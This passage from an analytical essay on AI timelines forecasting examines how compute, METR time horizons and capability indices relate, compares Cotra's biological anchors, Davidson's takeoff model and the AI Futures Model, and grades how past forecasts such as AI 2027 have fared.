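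They therefore also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods hardly vary. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families.

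A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss raised the share explained to 95%.

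The slope, γ, was about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The data cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute but only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider them decisive. A curve that flattens slightly as compute grows fits even better, at 97%.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the link to OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that the budget would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its past rate. On these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

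AI models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown starts. Suppose growth continues at its present rate for three years and then slows to half that rate. A milestone that was four years away still needs one year of progress at the original rate when the slowdown begins. That takes two years, so the milestone is one year late. A milestone that was seven years away still needs four years of progress, which take eight, so it is four years late.

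The size of the delay depends heavily on whether extra compute keeps helping as much as before. With the curve that allows for diminishing returns, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two. The projection also relies on one company's spending plans, so it is much better evidence that a slowdown would matter than that the delay would be seven years.

### If AI speeds up its own research

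The second equation includes experiments but no researchers, so in the model, an AI that could do the work of a thousand researchers wouldn't speed up progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption because compute may be the main bottleneck and to keep the mathematics simple. They accept that the model would stop working if such a feedback loop began.

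An appendix adds labour as an input, using estimates that it makes up about two-thirds of OpenAI's research input and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With labour included, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

That calculation counts only human staff. If AI also makes each researcher more productive, effective labour grows faster. The table applies the appendix's formula to several cases, starting from Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year.

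| Compute growth a year | Effective labour growth a year | Horizon growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.6× | 3.0× | 7.6 months |
| 2.2× | 1.6× | 1.9× | 13.5 months |
| 2.2× | 3.2× | 2.3× | 10.2 months |
| 2.2× | 8.4× | 3.0× | 7.6 months |

In the third row, AI doubles each researcher's output every year, which offsets a little under half of the slowdown. To offset all of it, effective labour would have to grow more than eightfold every year. A single jump in productivity would speed up efficiency growth only temporarily, because steady growth in efficiency requires steady growth in labour or experiments.

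Leaving out AI's own contribution was reasonable for the years up to early 2025, when METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers. It is hard to defend for 2026, because later METR data suggest that newer models speed developers up.

Horizons have also grown faster than the proportional link predicts. METR's horizon grew about 3.4-fold a year in the original paper and about tenfold a year in the November 2026 update, which is nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Over the same period, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute stayed at about fivefold a year.

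AI's help with research probably doesn't explain most of this. Horizons began to grow faster in 2024, before there was good evidence that AI helped researchers much. By the appendix's formula, effective labour would also have to grow about 100-fold a year to produce tenfold growth in horizons. More likely, developers got more from each FLOP once they began large-scale reinforcement learning. Total research compute may also have grown faster than the largest training runs, but outsiders have too little data to check.

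### From benchmark scores to time horizons

Ho and colleagues matched the capability scores behind the ECI with METR's published horizons. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models that had both and checked it on the other 40%. The correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.85, and gave this formula:

horizon in minutes = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

Here *C* is capability on their original scale, not training compute. For o3, *C* is 2.51. Multiplying by 3.69 and subtracting 4.58 gives 4.68, and e<sup>4.68</sup> is about 108 minutes. METR estimated 110 minutes.

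| Model | *C* | Converted horizon | METR's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 56 min |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 min | 39 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 110 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min |

The conversions are all accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But the formula was probably fitted to some of these models, so the conversion for a new model could easily be further off.

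Single benchmarks usually predict METR time horizons less well. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, predicted them with an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath's R² was 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon, and a line can easily fit so few points. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks are also mostly about software.

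The conversion is least reliable for models stronger than any in the original data. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 ECI points above GPT-5, which is 4.8 doublings of the time horizon at Epoch AI's rough rate of five points per doubling. METR's newer estimate for GPT-5 is 3 hours 34 minutes, so Fable 5.2 would have a horizon of about 100 hours. At 4.5 points per doubling, the result would be 144 hours, and at 5.5 it would be 73 hours.

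METR's highest horizon that month was 27 hours, which would require about eight ECI points per doubling of the horizon. The relation between the two measures may have changed, or METR's new tasks may be harder than older ones of the same length. The 27 hours may also belong to a weaker model than Fable 5.2. Horizons converted from the latest ECI scores are therefore likely to be off by a factor of several.

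METR's estimates also change. When METR moved to its larger task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by the equivalent of about three ECI points. According to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 870 minutes, then at 719 after correcting its curve-fitting. A formula fitted to the older estimates would need refitting after each change.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on a class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, although its author had expected about four times. At five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, a factor of 20 equals about 22 points, nearly the whole gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. The same ECI score can therefore correspond to very different horizons, even within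 software.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

METR's time horizon and the effective horizon length in Cotra's biological anchors report measure different things. People often confuse the two, which are both lengths of time and concern long tasks.

| | METR's time horizon | Cotra's effective horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A finished model | A training problem |
| What it measures | How long people take on tasks the model completes half the time | How much data a model must process to learn whether a change helped |
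| Unit | Human working time | Subjective seconds |
| What a larger value means | A more capable model | More expensive training |

A task can take a person a long time but have a short effective horizon length, or the reverse. A proof might take a mathematician a month, but if a computer can check each line as it is written, a model learning to write proofs gets feedback almost immediately. An editor can choose a newspaper's headline in a minute, but the paper may need months of sales figures to find out whether a new style of headline keeps subscribers.

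Noise also affects only Cotra's measure. If sales vary widely from week to week, a model needs many more examples to learn which headlines work, but the editor still takes a minute to choose one.

A forecaster therefore can't put METR's 27 hours into Cotra's formula for training compute. Language models train mostly by predicting the next token, with immediate feedback, yet they can now complete tasks that take people many hours.

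The two ideas may still have a causal connection. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition to explain why AI models struggle with long tasks. Developers train them mainly on short tasks because those are cheap to grade, and nobody can have a model practise founding a company a billion times. People have more experience of long projects, as well as whatever evolution has built into their brains. (A footnote acknowledges that Cotra defines horizons somewhat differently from METR.)

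If this explanation were complete, METR's horizons should have stopped growing once tasks became longer than the ones used in training. They have kept growing, so either developers have lengthened the training tasks or skills from short tasks carry over to long ones. If skills do carry over, that would favour Cotra's lower-compute anchors, which assume quick feedback. But METR's tasks are weak evidence that they do, because a program scores all of the tasks and developers can easily train on similar ones.

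### From effective compute to automated research

A forecaster who wants to know when AI will transform research also needs to convert capability into the share of the work that AI can do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) uses effective compute for this. He asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

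Davidson's model starts with a biological-anchors estimate of the effective compute needed to automate all tasks. It then assumes that automating 20% of them takes less, with a best guess of 10,000 times less, and fills in the levels between. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, including some in chip design and algorithm research, which speeds up the growth of effective compute and therefore further automation. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, but two if AI's help raised the growth to 100-fold a year.

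AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the feedback loop but uses METR's time-horizon chart instead of the human brain as its anchor. Each of its three stages ends with a different milestone.

1. AI automates coding. The modellers choose the time horizon that an AI would need to replace a company's whole coding staff, then extrapolate METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires.
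2. AI learns research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until progress approaches the limits of intelligence.

The model also allows for slower growth in chips and staff, so it doesn't simply extend METR's line. In the third stage, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas run out. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last under the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, considers most likely. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings take less and less time instead.

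The first stage depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. One is the time horizon an AI needs to replace the coders. Daniel Kokotajlo, another modeller, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, which would take six years at METR's original pace or three at the November 2026 pace.

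The other is whether doublings get easier. The modellers expect them to, because a person who can plan and learn well enough for a one-year project needs few new skills for a ten-year one. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after five years. If each takes 5% less, that takes ten years, and if they all take six months, it never happens. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that this parameter alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding by about two decades.

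Kwa's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons altogether. It links effective compute directly to *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

*f* = σ(*v* · ln(effective compute / *E*<sub>half</sub>))

The function σ is the logistic curve, *E*<sub>half</sub> is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly extra capability turns into automation. The pace is set by the tasks people still do, so if AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, research labour becomes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as productive. It doubles when AI does half the tasks and rises 100-fold when AI does 99%. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and half of the tasks in January 2026, which would make research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive.

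This avoids having to interpret very long horizons, but *v* is just as hard to estimate. Within Kwa's range for *v*, going from 50% to 99% automation could require from about 1,000 to more than 200 million times as much effective compute. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

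Researchers could instead measure the link between horizons and research speed. In a separate note for METR (2026), Kwa says this would require recording how much time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing the rest by hand, for tasks of each length and models with different horizons. Benchmark scores don't include this data, but screen recordings or logs from coding tools might. Kokotajlo would also rather extrapolate measured speed-ups than time horizons, if enough good studies existed.

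### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

All these conversions are least reliable when a developer finds a new way to turn compute into capability. The Llama and Qwen models that Whitfill and colleagues tested differ mainly in how much pretraining they had, so the study's slope of 0.454 can't be used to predict how much more reinforcement learning would lengthen the horizon.

OpenAI's o1 and o3 show how large the difference can be. According to SemiAnalysis, both use the same base model, and o3 came out four months after o1. METR's horizon estimate rose from 39 minutes to 110, which at a slope of 0.454 corresponds to about ten times as much effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, four months should increase effective compute only about 2.6-fold. An analyst can attribute the rest to a sudden gain in efficiency, but only after seeing the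 jump.

OpenAI probably didn't build GPT-5 on a much better pretrained model. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) cites this as some evidence that the company expected extra reinforcement learning to help more than extra pretraining.

Gains from scaling up reinforcement learning may not continue at the same pace. Suppose reinforcement learning grows from 1% of a company's training compute to 50% in two years, while the total grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. Its share can at most double after that, so its compute soon can't grow faster than the total. Kokotajlo suspects that this scale-up caused the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, and he expects growth to slow towards its long-run average. A conversion to time horizons fitted to those years would then predict horizons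 that are too long, while one fitted to earlier years would not have predicted the acceleration.

Whitfill and colleagues' first equation gives each model a single horizon, but a reasoning model's horizon depends on how much compute it uses at run time. If developers raised that amount every year while training compute also grew, the fitted slope for training compute would include both effects. Horizon growth could then slow because users wouldn't pay for more run-time compute, even if training compute kept growing as before.

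A better test would repeat the Llama and Qwen comparison with a family of reasoning models, varying pretraining, reinforcement learning and the run-time budget separately and measuring the time horizon each time. The developer would have to run this test, because outsiders can vary only the run-time budget.

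## How forecasts made with each framework have fared

Someone can be good at predicting a measure, such as the longest time horizon METR will report next year, but bad at predicting an event, such as the arrival of AI that can replace a company's researchers. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But two people can agree about the scores and still be decades apart on the date if one thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how far AI has to go. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario AI 2027 and whose median date was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several more decades.

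Most of the dates people have given for transformative AI are still in the future, so we can mainly score predictions of the measures themselves. One exception is a mathematics forecast from a December 2024 survey, cited in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). More than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solved one of those problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

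### The inputs to the biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for a transformative model, and by 2022 Cotra had moved the median to 2040. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of the report's assumptions have held up well but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. It is too early to check the date, but most of the inputs can be compared with real values.

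| Input | Cotra's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | Probably $100–400 million |
| Computation per dollar | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2025 | About 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP at full speed |
| Largest training run | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025 | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold growth a year | About threefold growth a year |
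| Compute required | 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, depending on the anchor | Unknown |

Cotra's forecast for the largest training run was very accurate, partly because two errors cancelled. Developers spent less than Cotra expected but got more computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the best chips supplied 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar, ten times Cotra's figure for 2025. At that price, training Grok 4 would have cost about $120 million with every chip at full speed, or $360 million at a third of full speed.

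Cotra and Davidson's biggest mistake was underestimating how fast efficiency would grow. Alexander relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Davidson's later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold instead of the expected 2.8-fold or so, but faster efficiency growth accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

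To see how each error changes the forecast date, suppose human-level AI needs 10<sup>12</sup> times as much effective compute as GPT-3 used in 2020, which is roughly the increase Alexander has in mind.

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth a year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as forecast | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
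| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting efficiency alone brings the date forward by more than eight years, and correcting physical compute alone by less than four. Crox got a similar result from Davidson's full model, whose median moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra's own median was later than the 2042 in the first row because Cotra expected growth to slow to about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

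Cotra had warned about this input, writing "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". The estimate came mostly from Hernandez and Brown's work on image classifiers, which measured efficiency gains on an easy target, where progress was slower than at the frontier. Cotra then lowered the rate further. Keeping the measured rate of 1.7-fold a year would have closed less than a third of the gap between Cotra's estimate and threefold a year, so most of the error came from the choice of evidence.

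### Would better inputs have rescued the forecast?

Alexander thinks correcting the efficiency assumption alone would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. The corrected date of about 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect, but they could be wrong too. The date also depends on how fast efficiency grew, which is uncertain. If efficiency doubled each year, the calculation above would give 2034.

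Updating Cotra's model with forecasters' 2022 estimates of its inputs would have made its forecast worse. That summer, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters answered questions about several of these inputs. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run of 2030 was about $100 million, and the highest 5% of forecasts began at about $250 million. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, which already exceeded the tournament's forecast for 2024. The forecasters correctly expected efficiency to grow faster than Cotra had, but their low spending forecasts had a much larger effect. Putting all their answers into Cotra's model moved its median from about 2050 to about 2090.

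In fairness to the forecasters, the tournament took place before ChatGPT, and one of its efficiency questions was about image classifiers rather than a transformative model. Still, they were working two years after Cotra and got the trend in spending badly wrong, even though Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Better inputs for the forecasts became available only later.

Nobody can check the remaining input, the compute required, until somebody builds the AI. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor hardly matters, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out and the model gives nearly the same date with only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days. This is true only if the middle of the range is about right. One critic of the tournament comparison lowered the compute required to a level that seemed reasonable, kept Cotra's other inputs, and got a median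 of about 2030. Two different corrections therefore lead to the same date, and nobody can tell from progress so far which is right.

Faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important. The short- and medium-horizon anchors are 3.5 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes more than six years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and just over three at 10.7-fold.

Cotra's forecast would have improved more from a wider range of inputs than from a better single guess. Marius Hobbhahn, who correctly expected faster efficiency growth, pointed out that Cotra had treated the halving times for prices and efficiency as fixed numbers. This made the forecast overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

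### Time horizons after 20 months

In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured for any model was about one hour. METR's original paper gave two trends for extrapolating from it, the average since 2019 and a faster one for recent models. The table shows the time horizon each trend predicts for November 2026, and adds a projection with a round four-month doubling time for comparison.

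| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (average since 2019) | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 143 days (models from 2024) | 4.3 | 19 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 32 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month, an increase of 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The recent trend therefore gave a much more accurate forecast than the long-run average.

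The 27 hours come from a different set of tasks, which makes the comparison inexact. METR's previous change of tasks, in January, raised GPT-5's measured horizon by a factor of 1.55. If the November change had a similar effect, the comparable horizon would be about 17 hours and the doubling time about 4.9 months. The seven-month trend would hold only if the new tasks inflated horizons almost fourfold, which is more than the factor of 2.3 by which ErnestScribbler thinks a systematic error in human times could shift them. The evidence is good enough to reject a doubling time of seven months for this period but not to choose between four months and five.

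In late 2025, when the longest published horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee polled colleagues about the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by then and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between the two on a logarithmic scale gives a median of about 22 hours. The seven-month trend would have reached only about 10 hours, so the staff's forecasts relied heavily on the faster trend continuing.

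So far they look well calibrated, since 27 hours lies between the two thresholds. But only 10 people answered one question and 12 the other, and they put the chance of a clear answer at only about 60%. Their doubt was reasonable, because the poll assumed that METR would still report something like its existing measure, and it is debatable whether the new tasks count as that.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Simply extending the trend gave slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case growth had sped up. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

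On the published figures, Cotra's January forecast was nearly right and the March revision was about four times too high. But the revised guess was about tasks like those METR was using in March, and explicitly about what METR would find if it could still measure such long horizons. Cotra doubted that colleagues could build enough more such tasks. They did build harder tasks, but nobody has published a reliable figure for the strongest models on the old ones, where METR doesn't trust measurements above 16 hours. The rough conversion from the ECI gives about 100 hours for Claude Fable 5.2, so both forecasts might be right about different sets of tasks.

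Other forecasters mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Most members of the LEAP forecasting panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it did so in April. Todd, who also took part, had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

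A few people instead overestimated progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. METR's November update shows no slowdown yet, since its doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

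### How the AI 2027 authors changed their minds

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe a world in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered that year the most likely, but their medians were later. Both can be true because a distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become.

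Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have still moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, after models did much better than expected on MMLU and a mathematics benchmark, and then to 2031 by April 2025. The next table shows later forecasts. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and a superhuman AI researcher is AI that it would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

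| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Two early forecasting models |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model and slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | Mid-2030 (had been early 2032) | Faster growth in time horizons |
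| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Data on productivity and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The later dates forecast in January 2026 came mostly from changes to the model. With typical settings, the original model predicted that an AI coder somewhat stronger than the automated coder would arrive in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller speed-up from early automation, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added another year, as did counting the compute needed for experiments. Various new parameter values added the last year, including 0.6 years because 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected.

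New evidence mattered more in the spring. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because he was impressed by one model, Opus 4.6. That change is more than one and a half doublings.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to depend less on time horizons by also extrapolating revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo's simplest version of the speed-up method assumes that AI makes coding twice as fast today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for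 an automated coder is May 2028. Kokotajlo found it striking that the fuller versions of all three methods gave nearly the same date. But one person chose the inputs to all three, and the forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

The largest recent revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

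A miss that large is a good reason to distrust the model, and they say they couldn't confidently explain why it failed. The new forecast also has a weakness, which is that it depends mainly on one assessment whose best evidence readers can't see. METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3, in which case AI could have contributed much less to it.

### Grading the scenario itself

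In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) check the numerical predictions in their own scenario, AI 2027, by calculating how fast reality moved compared with each one. Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised this to 75%. By August 2026, their estimate was 70 to 90%.

Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the leading company at $38 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

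Whether the time-horizon forecast was nearly perfect or clearly wrong depends on which version counts as the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo find that METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The published curve is the fairer one to grade because it is what readers saw in 2025.

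The choice of tasks matters even more. The ratio of 111 that Naam calculated for real requests inside OpenAI is uncertain, but no plausible correction would bring the time horizon on that work close to the one in AI 2027. AI 2027 was fairly accurate for METR's tasks but far too optimistic for the work in the only detailed company records that outsiders have seen.

The authors also graded their own predictions for 2025. The pace is roughly 60% when averaged across categories, 75% when averaged across individual predictions, and 84% when taken as the median of individual predictions.

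### Can a compute forecast compete?

Forecasts of compute have done well. In a 2021 scenario for the following five years, Kokotajlo expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Nardo (2026) counts this as correct in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Meta's largest Llama model that year used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Cotra's implied figure for 2025 was within about 25% of Grok 4's training compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge compute growth to be mostly on pace with AI 2027, except perhaps for the largest training run, because they doubt that any company had substantially exceeded the compute used to train GPT-4.5. Their grade for the largest run is mostly guesswork, since developers publish so little about their training.

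These successes aren't comparable with a correct forecast of a time horizon, because companies plan their data centres years ahead, which makes compute easier to predict than what the resulting models can do. A fair comparison would use compute to predict the same horizon on the same date.

Nobody seems to have published such a forecast in March 2025, but Whitfill and colleagues' later formula shows roughly what it would have been. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula implies that horizons double every 7.6 months, so a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have become about six hours by November 2026. That forecast does worse than the recent trend in horizons and about as well as the seven-month average, which it matches because they fitted the formula to the same years. Their actual forecast, that slower growth in compute will delay long horizons, applies mainly after 2028. Davidson's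 dates are also still in the future. The compute framework therefore has a good record of forecasting compute, but almost no record of forecasting capability.

### How many tests is this?

Since early 2025, most of these forecasts have missed in the same direction, but they weren't independent tests. The forecasts from Cotra, the METR staff, Todd, the LEAP panel and AI 2027 all depended on whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so forecasters who expected this did well on several questions at once. If gains from reinforcement learning had faded in 2025, the same forecasters would have been wrong on all of them, and the cautious ones would now have the better record.

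The horizon forecasts for 2026 are also all scored against METR's measurements, so if METR has overestimated how long people need for its longest tasks, every one of them would have to be rescored. Capability indices provide little independent check, because they cover many of the same models and have shown the same acceleration.

A few people have longer forecasting records, and their forecasts have been more accurate about technology than about its effects. Nardo finds that most of the technical claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but that most of the political and cultural claims didn't. This is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates for transformative AI, which people define by its effects on the world.

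The AI 2027 team's latest forecast should be the first of these dates that anyone can check soon, since 2027 ends in 13 months. The result may still be unclear, because the forecast no longer applies if companies or governments slow development, and the milestone depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, a choice it may never have to make in public.
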